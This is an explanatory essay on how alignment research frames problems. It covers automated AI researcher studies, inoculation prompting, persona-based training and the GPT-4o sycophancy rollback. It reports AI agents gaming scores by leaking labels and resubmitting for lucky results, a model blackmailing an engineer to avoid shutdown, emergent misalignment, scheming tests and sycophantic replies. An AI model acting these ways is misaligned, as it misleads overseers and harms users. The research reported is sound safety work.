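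A more radical possibility is that the original frame was wrong. Cammarata, who helped find the best-known example of superposition, now thinks researchers misread it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons make sense with better tools, and that many of their seemingly unrelated jobs are related. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". A preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, suggests that about 90% have one main job. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. If that holds up, researchers may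 have spent years improving a tool for separating concepts that individual neurons already kept mostly separate.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from splitting whole models into parts. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His main reasons are new needs rather than disappointing results. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors have to look inside them, and the company needs to explain why its models have sometimes attacked real computer systems or tried to hide what they had done.

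## What happens when AI agents do research inside a fixed frame?

Interpretability researchers took about two years to ask whether lowering reconstruction error was useful. AI agents can now try more methods in a week than a team of people can in months, but people usually still choose the problem and the score. In two studies Anthropic published in 2026, agents improved the scores much more than human researchers did. How much this helps alignment depends on how well the scores measure progress on the problem.

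### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, where a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. The agents' score was **performance gap recovered** (PGR), the share of the gap that the strong model closes between the weak supervisor's performance and the ceiling set by training on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a PGR of 0.23 means the strong model is right about 67% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means about 89%.

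The strong model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, a task that had gone badly in the 2023 experiments. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked about 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

Each agent proposed its own ideas, trained models and sent the predictions to a scoring service. It could also read the other agents' findings and code. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit as often as they liked, so scores on the test data guided their search. The 0.97 is somewhat inflated because picking the best of many noisy scores favors lucky ones. The comparison with human researchers is also uneven, since they tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones.

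Some high scores came from exploiting the set-up. Agents found patterns in the data that gave answers away, kept the luckiest of many training runs, and used the scoring service to learn correct labels. Some bypassed the weak supervisor, which raised the PGR without showing anything about how to supervise a stronger model. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the team detected and disqualified these entries. But nobody on the team had predicted the exploits, and agents found new ones after the researchers patched the old ones. Some exploits even worked on test questions from a different source, so the usual check on unfamiliar data would have missed them.

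### Taking the ideas elsewhere

Wen and colleagues tested whether the ideas depended on the chatbot data by applying two of the best to maths and coding tasks. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where it did twice as well as the best human-tuned method. The other idea reached 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

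The researchers also tested a method in the system Anthropic uses to train its own models, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the strong model. It treats each weak label as an unreliable report, estimates how much to trust it, and corrects it using the strong model's leanings. The method gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's leanings were too faint to correct many labels, and the researchers suspect their way of measuring those leanings was too crude.

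Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but in the technical report its PGR was only 0.78. If the technical report is right, nobody has yet tried the best idea at that scale. The failure still shows that a method can do well on the agents' score by relying on something missing elsewhere.

### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

PGR measures progress on one problem with a single number. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Each team of five agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. The teams tried to improve small open models, and each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

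Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method had closed. They combined these results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 43%, while an ordinary average would give 63%. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its combined score is zero.

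The researchers added several checks:

- They kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents.
- They rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.
- A separate AI monitor read each method's code before training and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
- They audited the best methods with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI system invents a scenario and talks to the model, and another rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

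Across 1,601 methods, the agents closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a proxy for what the user wants). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also did better in nearly all the audits and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' records, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. None of these attempts produced a winning method.

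The human comparison involved 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 in total, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average.

But the people never saw how their ideas scored, so they couldn't improve them. Because the overall score was a geometric mean, an idea that didn't move one of the benchmarks got zero. An agent could see this and fix the problem. On deception, Anthropic reports that the six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 82% for the agents' best method in one run, but that the best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest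 that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find.

The tests give limited support to the claim that the methods preserved the models' other abilities. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the tests were too small to distinguish drops of less than about 11 to 13 points from noise, so passing could rule out only larger drops.

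In a final experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the ten failures together in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours they had closed 65% of the gap, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. The experiment went much better than the April trial on Sonnet 4, perhaps because the agents searched directly on the model they were trying to improve. However, the agents also optimized for the kind of audit that produced the 65% figure, while Anthropic's training has to prevent many problems outside these ten.

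### One benchmark or several?

Chen and colleagues tested whether the agents needed several benchmarks. They had one team work on prompt injection and scored its methods on a single benchmark. In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes. The best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on another, and it made the model worse on a third. Yet it closed 69% of the gap on a fourth benchmark, the one the main study had kept hidden. A researcher who checked only that hidden benchmark would have concluded that the method worked in general.

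The researchers then repeated the test on jailbreaks, with three teams that each optimized a different benchmark. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks it hadn't seen was close to zero. On two of the three benchmarks, the methods with the largest gains tended to make models refuse harmless requests too. The researchers had expected this and rejected such methods; otherwise, the agents might have reduced jailbreaks by making the models useless.

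Optimizing several benchmarks did produce methods that worked more widely, but not every gain in the score made the models safer. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions in the ranking. Lower audit scores are safer:

| Method's position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
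| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. The benchmarks may have provided no useful guidance beyond that point, in which case the agents spent much of their effort improving a proxy. It is also possible that such small models couldn't become much safer, or that audit results kept improving too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. The researchers haven't run the experiments that would distinguish between these explanations.

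### Agents that choose the same method

For most of the ten failures, nearly all the methods aimed at a given failure used the same type of training. For sycophancy, 98% used a published technique that trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another. The agents had started by reading the same survey of earlier research, and they could see which methods were already scoring well.

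This resembles the train designers, who all thought of collecting newspapers separately after reading the same information sheets. In the August study, people and agents also converged on a similar method. The best human idea for reducing deception and the agents' best method both trained the model on its own honest answers, so that it would answer the same way under pressure as it does without pressure.

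Convergence is sometimes reasonable. When the researchers allowed only the simplest type of training on sycophancy, the agents closed at most 6% of the gap, compared with 26% when they could use any method, so the agents had a good reason to favour the published technique. They also changed course on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, switching to a different type of training about halfway through, once it started to score better.

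To find out whether the agents were missing better ideas, the researchers repeated the search on two failures and accepted a method only if an AI judge found it surprising. On power seeking, the new winner scored no higher than the old one but was much safer in the audits. On sycophancy, it closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% for the ordinary search at a similar stage, but it did worse in the audits and was barely safer than the untrained model. The agents' usual choices had therefore hidden at least one better method. The sycophancy result shows that looking further afield can also turn up better ways to satisfy the benchmarks without fixing the failure. (Each search ran only once, so luck may explain some of this.)

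### Did it help to give agents a starting direction?

If agents converge too quickly, starting them in different places might help. The two studies tested this in several ways and reached different conclusions:

| Study | What the agents received | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A different, vague direction for each agent | One team of nine with directions, one without | Faster progress and a higher final score |
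| Wen and colleagues | Specific ideas that Claude had written in advance | Informal development runs | Much worse than vague directions |
| Chen and colleagues | One detailed human idea for the whole team | 30 runs with an idea, 30 without | Similar scores |
| Chen and colleagues | Five detailed human ideas, one per agent, on jailbreaks | Seven runs for each condition | Similar scores |

In April, for example, one agent's direction was to use interpretability tools, and another's was to give some training examples more weight. Agents without directions soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially having the strong model learn from its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human score.

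In August, different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 jailbreak methods. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and measured how evenly the agents used them. With five different ideas, the early search was about as varied as one that used 3.7 families equally, compared with 2.8 when all five agents shared one idea. In the second half of the runs, the figure was about 1.3 whatever ideas the agents had started with.

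That experiment makes one explanation less likely, which is that the August ideas failed to help only because the whole team shared them. Several others remain:

- Vague directions may leave agents room to adapt, while a detailed idea can commit them to something that doesn't work. The April development runs support this, but neither study compared vague directions, detailed ideas and no guidance in one full experiment.
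- The literature survey may have drawn the August agents towards the same methods wherever they started. Nobody has tested starting directions with and without the survey.
- Opus 4.8 may need less guidance than Opus 4.6. Testing this would mean giving both models the same directions on the same problem.
- Known techniques may already have suited the August failures, whereas the known methods for weak-to-strong supervision recovered less than a quarter of the gap. This is also untested.
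- The April result may owe something to luck. It rests on one team per condition, and agents that share findings don't count as nine independent trials.

The August comparison used far more runs, so it is better evidence that detailed human ideas don't help much, but it doesn't show that vague directions are useless. Neither study tested what happens when someone changes the problem, because every direction concerned where to look for methods and none changed the definition of success. The results therefore don't show whether agents need people to frame their research.

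### Research without a clear test

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has one objective score, which most alignment problems lack. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine what could go wrong when agents work on problems without such a score. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next is safe to use, and argue that it could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if no agent deliberately sabotages the research.

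Their argument starts from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model shows about a far more capable one. If people train agents on flawed judgements, the agents' work will contain errors that the same people fail to notice.

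Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect it to be worse with AI agents. Training rewards agents for work that looks right to people, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers won't know to look for them. Agents with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes, and agents can produce more research than anyone has time to check.

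In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of AISI's alignment team, explains why this may not work in alignment research. Researchers who want an AI system to make money can let it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and learn from the results at each stage. Nobody can safely release a misaligned superintelligence to find out whether an alignment method has failed.

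Bowkis and colleagues also argue that people can combine sound results wrongly. Suppose a model takes ten tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. A safe model always passes, and a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the model was equally likely to be scheming or safe before the tests and it passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rely on the same false assumption, which would let a scheming model pass every time. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 1 in 11. Every test result is correct, and running a hundred more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce that chance.

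One commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a LessWrong summary of the argument, expects people to trust AI-generated research less from the start. The main harm would then be lost productivity, with millions of AI-written papers worth only thousands of human ones. That distrust would limit the damage if people discounted the whole body of evidence. Discounting each paper separately wouldn't be enough, because thousands of weak results that share an assumption can still add up to false confidence.

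Another commenter thinks the problem is more basic than how evidence is combined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts used data from a period when house prices had only risen to estimate how likely loans were to fail together. Their calculations made sense within that frame, and a better way of combining them might not have helped, because none of the analysts had a reason to question where the data came from. The commenter wants automated research to include reframing problems as a basic ability.

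### How far do the August results answer this?

The August study shows that agents can fix measurable failures, and that their fixes often work outside the benchmarks they optimized for. This is evidence against the view that automated alignment research could only produce higher scores. But Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them already existed, and they warn, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

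The hidden benchmarks and audits help catch errors in individual results, but people still had to make the less clear-cut decisions, such as which ten failures mattered, which benchmarks measured them and how large a loss of ability was acceptable. Such decisions can easily go wrong. In the prompt injection experiment, the choice of hidden benchmark determined whether a narrow method looked general.

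The study barely addresses how to combine evidence, because nobody used its results to decide whether a model was safe overall. Its checks may also share weaknesses, since the agents, monitors, auditor and audit's judge were all Claude models. If Claude models tend to overlook a certain kind of deception, the agents might not fix it and the audits might miss it. The study gives no evidence that this happened, but repeating the audits with another company's models, or with people, would be a useful test.

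### When agents replace the score themselves

Agents sometimes go beyond the frame they are given. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects in which Arcadia Impact's alignment team gave groups of four to six Claude agents a task and a score. In one, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. Their methods reached the maximum score almost immediately, which the researchers hadn't intended. The agents then designed harder tests for themselves, used them to improve their methods and produced a correct and useful result. When the researchers repeated the project, the agents did much the same.

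This was the most successful of the three projects. The researchers think the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise the score. That explanation is plausible but untested. The agents changed the measure but not the task.

Another project went badly. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post, and AI judges scored each draft. The agents soon noticed that the same draft could get very different scores, and began resubmitting identical drafts in the hope of a lucky one. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers asked the agents to try something new, changed the scoring, and even gave them a better draft to build on, but each time they went back to resubmitting. (The researchers had also told them in advance what the post should conclude, which may have encouraged them to treat the task as a game.)

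In both projects, the agents had worked out that the score was a poor measure of the quality of their work, but they looked for a better measure only when they had nothing left to gain from the score.

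## Can a new frame reveal solutions the old one hid?

In Anthropic's studies, the agents searched for methods to solve a problem that people had already chosen. Sometimes alignment researchers change the problem itself, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Two other changes of question, one about models that cheat in training and one about what kind of thing a language model is, led to experiments that researchers had little reason to run under the old question.

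### From stopping cheating to containing it

**Reward hacking** means earning reward without doing the task. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests might write a function that returns the answer to the one test it can see and fails on every other input. Researchers usually ask how to stop this, and the usual answer is better oversight, such as harder tests or more careful reviewers. This can be expensive and may become impossible once models surpass the people who check them.

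In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) to write code with security flaws that nobody had asked for. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this spread of narrow bad behaviour **emergent misalignment**.

Developers can also ask how to keep cheating from spreading to other behavior when some of it gets past the overseers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning in late 2025. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed substantially reduced emergent misalignment.

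### Why permission can limit the spread

Two teams developed this technique, **inoculation prompting**, at about the same time, and published it under the same main title. It works roughly as follows, with invented probabilities:

1. A training example pairs an ordinary coding request with a cheating solution. The model gives that solution a probability of 1 in 1,000. Fine-tuning penalizes the model by −ln(probability), which is 6.9 here.
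2. Training changes the model to make the solution more likely. The model could learn to cheat on this kind of problem only, but becoming an assistant that cares little about what users want would also lower the penalty.
3. The researchers add a sentence to the request, asking for code that works only on the given test. Cheating now follows the instruction, so its probability might rise to 1 in 2, and the penalty falls to 0.7.
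4. Training has less to correct, so there is less pressure to change how the model behaves in general.
5. The researchers remove the sentence before anyone uses the model. Ordinary requests no longer call for cheating.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares this to raising a child. Praising a child for bullying teaches bullying, but praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting.

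In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on two harmless traits by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals.

The meaning of the added sentence matters. In an experiment with insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented emergent misalignment, while a very similar prompt that didn't mention them failed to. The researchers also taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method worked less well with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals.

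In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to reward hacking and three other kinds of flawed training data. They trained a small model, Qwen 2, entirely on cheating solutions. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct solutions more often than before training, probably because even cheating solutions teach a model how to write code.

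If the explanation is right, prompts that produce more of the bad behaviour before training should inoculate better. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues checked, the two were correlated, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case was Qwen 2, which didn't cheat before training with any prompt, yet inoculation worked on it. This counts against the explanation, though Qwen 2 had not yet been trained to follow instructions and may have learned to follow the added sentence during the same training.

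### Where inoculation fails

Small changes in wording can ruin the effect. When researchers tried to inoculate a model against agreeing with users' wrong answers, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often fail to bring out the unwanted behaviour at all, perhaps because the model refuses. Wichers and colleagues also found early signs that the protection fades with longer training, and two of their six models became more willing to misbehave on request. Developers also have to know which behaviour to name in the prompt.

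The most serious problem is that a cue may still trigger the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same formatting as those 90 answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time. But when the test included the prompt, the rate was nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the behaviour. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar wording brought the behaviour back.

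Anthropic's reinforcement learning differs from these experiments in two ways that seem to help. The model learns from its own answers, and it writes out its reasoning first. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written itself, the exact training prompt produced misaligned replies to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Harmless and opposite prompts produced no misaligned replies. Training on written reasoning also reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it. These experiments used fine-tuning, so it is still uncertain how large the effect is in reinforcement learning.

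Later work has changed the problem again, as happens in design when problem and solution co-evolve. Researchers now also want to keep the useful things a model learns from flawed data and to avoid creating new triggers for unwanted behaviour. In one test in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), ordinary inoculation cut leakage of an unwanted trait from 0.89 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, but retention of the wanted trait fell from 90% to 19%. Inoculating only the bad examples gave leakage of 0.14 and retention of 96%. However, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) finds that leakage rises when the filter misses bad examples, so somebody still has to spot the cheating, which inoculation was supposed to make unnecessary. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may help with triggers. It finds that prompts that bring the behaviour back tend to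 produce internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's, so developers could use this similarity to choose which prompts to test.

### A character learned from text

Researchers often think of a trained AI system as an agent that maximizes reward, so they ask what the rewards encourage. Marks and colleagues describe a different view, which they say others have discussed since at least 2022. In this view, a language model first learns to simulate many characters by learning to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

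On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the user asked for the flaws, the code is only evidence that the Assistant follows instructions.

Stories seem to influence the character too. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal. Because the opening words set up a story, the example is better evidence of where the model gets its ideas about AI than of what it would do.

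If the Assistant is partly based on what people have written about AI, developers might improve it by changing the text. A researcher who thinks only about rewards has little reason to try this. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four small models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios:

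| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers had written thousands of documents for each scenario in the first group, so the 9% alone could mean the model had learned the answers. The 6% is better evidence because those scenarios had no matching documents. After both models received the same further training and were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

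After the further training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on role models. The documents about aligned AI also failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Choosing the better of two described actions is also much easier than behaving well through a long task.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried similar documents on Anthropic's models. In their main test, an AI agent is about to be shut down and can blackmail the engineer responsible. Combining documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) with stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

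Training a model directly on scenarios like the tests could reduce misbehaviour on those tests to about 1%, but the model didn't improve as much in broader audits. Training it to advise users about their own ethical dilemmas worked about as well on the tests, using one twenty-eighth as much text, and produced better results in the audits.

### Does the character survive later training?

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training overrides what a model learns from such documents. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (word fragments) about AI dispatchers who assign crews to trading runs according to a fair charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

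The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured saving money over following the charter. After this change, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

The documents also helped only partly with rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. One model followed those rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition in a simple invented world, and they expect AI companies to have better methods. But flawed examples are common in real training, so the 2% result is a serious objection.

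This seems to conflict with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. Those improvements probably lasted because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. In one experiment by Baines and colleagues, the rewards fitted both motives equally well, and the documents increased charter-following by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 after ordinary fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues also cite a March 2026 study in which Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear when models were trained to reason. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) suggests that models may learn characters from text, while reinforcement learning entrenches them. If so, developers need the text and the reinforcement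 learning to favour the same character.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) combines training documents with inoculation, and the combined method has the same weakness as ordinary inoculation. Cues such as a mention of a sandbox raised the model's misalignment score from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51.

A more basic doubt is whether the character explains everything a model does. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model liked and a harmful one. Although it was writing as the user, not the Assistant, it made the coin favour the task it liked 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. The version without later training showed no such preference. A forum post, *role playing vs self modelling*, objects that the Assistant is unlike other roles because the model's actual situation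 matches the role. A model playing the Assistant has real users and tools, whereas one playing John F. Kennedy has no White House. Experience in training may therefore shape the Assistant in ways that stories don't.

### Useful reframing or a lower bar?

A new frame can make a problem easier by revealing a better route to the goal, or by dropping part of the goal unnoticed. One way to tell which has happened is to ask whether a critic of the frame would accept the argument that solving the new problem still advances the original goal. People who like the frame are a weaker test because they tend to assume this already.

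Counting colours on the mutilated chessboard gives an argument that is easy to check in the problem's original terms. Someone who cares only about placing dominoes can still see that each one covers a black square and a white square. Accepting 30 dominoes as close enough would instead weaken the requirement to cover every square.

Whether inoculation counts as a solution the old frame hid depends on the goal. Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code. This nearly eliminated the broad misbehaviour, but the models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. That didn't help anyone who wanted safe code, so if the goal is a model that does its job properly, the new question sets a lower standard. The prompts Wichers and colleagues used do better, because they named the cheating itself and reduced it.

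The argument is stronger if the goal is to avoid dangerous AI. Even a critic who thinks developers should concentrate on stopping reward hacking can accept, without believing anything about characters, that a model that cheats on code is less dangerous if it doesn't also lie and sabotage. But the argument holds only if the protection lasts in ordinary use, and the hidden triggers are a good reason to doubt that. Inoculation is therefore acceptable as a second line of defence if developers also test for those triggers, but it doesn't justify giving up on better oversight.

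The character frame is harder to defend. Its most ambitious argument is that an AI system will behave well if the Assistant has good character. A critic who expects reinforcement learning to produce a reward-seeking agent, whatever character the system starts with, has no reason to accept this.

A more modest argument is stronger, because the critic can accept that the blackmail attempts Kutasov and colleagues counted became less frequent without accepting the explanation for it. The critic would still want to see the experiment repeated with rewards that encourage cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in that case, and the charter experiment suggests that a few bad examples could undo much of the benefit. So the documents seem worth adding to training, but developers still need to get the rewards right.

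This test favours established frames, since critics may reject a good idea before anyone has worked out the argument for it. A new frame that fails the test may still deserve more research, but somebody should keep working on the original problem in the meantime.

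## How could a research organization notice it is solving a proxy?

A critic can often see which part of the goal a frame leaves out. People working inside the frame find this harder, especially when their organization has divided the problem among several teams and given each a score to improve.

### Why organizations miss it

Statisticians worry about false alarms, where they see an effect that isn't there, and misses, where they overlook one that is. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, added the **error of the third kind**, which is solving the wrong problem. More data reduces the first two errors but not the third. A team that tests its deception detector on a million factual questions instead of a thousand gets a more precise estimate of the detector's accuracy on factual questions, which may be the wrong thing to measure.

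*Management of Type III Error in Problem Identification* says this error is often ignored and its sources are hard to identify. One source is specialist training. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* notes that consultants tend to see any situation as a problem in their own field, so an industrial engineer may blame the flow of materials while a colleague blames the company's structure.

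The way a company organizes its work can have the same effect. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied firms that made photolithographic aligners, machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer so that light can print the chip's pattern. They collected data on every development project between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The core technology hardly changed, but four times a new way of fitting the parts together made a new company the market leader. The established firm failed, usually despite having invested heavily in the new generation of machines.

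Henderson and Clark distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they fit together, which they call architectural knowledge. Once an industry settles on a design, firms set up a team for each component and stop thinking about the whole. Their knowledge of the whole survives in habits, such as who talks to whom, which information people ignore, and where engineers look first when something goes wrong. These habits save time, but when the links between components change, they lead teams to discuss the wrong things.

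Kasper Instruments had about half the market for contact aligners, which press the mask against the wafer. This can damage both, so firms began to make proximity aligners, which leave a small gap. The mechanism that sets the gap hardly affects the result in a contact aligner, but it is critical in a proximity aligner, where its accuracy depends on how it works with the rest of the machine. Kasper modified its old mechanism slightly and sold the new machine as an extension of its existing products.

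When customers complained about the accuracy of Kasper's proximity aligner, Kasper blamed the customers' processing errors, because such errors had caused most of the trouble with contact aligners. When Canon brought out a much better proximity aligner, a team at Kasper judged it by the criteria for contact aligners and called it "merely a copy" of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981. Another leading firm, GCA, later said the same about a Nikon machine. GCA had organized its engineers by component, and few of them were responsible for how the components interacted.

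Kasper had other troubles too, including several changes of top management, and many of the interviews took place years after it was clear which firms had succeeded. Henderson and Clark checked the accounts with the people involved and with company records where they could, but a study of one turbulent industry can't show how often firms organized this way notice a change in time.

An AI company could easily make Kasper's mistake. Suppose one team trains models and another monitors their written reasoning. If new training methods let models do more without writing anything down, the training team would see better scores, the monitoring team would see fewer alarms, and both would report progress.

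### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), one user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking so clearly.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately couldn't reveal this combined effect.

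Before the release, the model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good test results. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had published guidelines against it, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems.

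The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. The new reward trained the model to earn users' approval, and the test then measured whether users approved, so flattery would raise both the reward and the test results.

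Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks OpenAI made its training more complicated faster than it improved its tests, and that researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. Willison considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting the measurements over its testers, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Lambert also notes that slightly odd models are common, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they have doubts about half of all updates, letting every doubt block a release would be very disruptive. A less disruptive rule would be to examine an update more closely whenever a tester has doubts. Public tests for sycophancy already existed, and running one might have let OpenAI measure what its testers had vaguely sensed.

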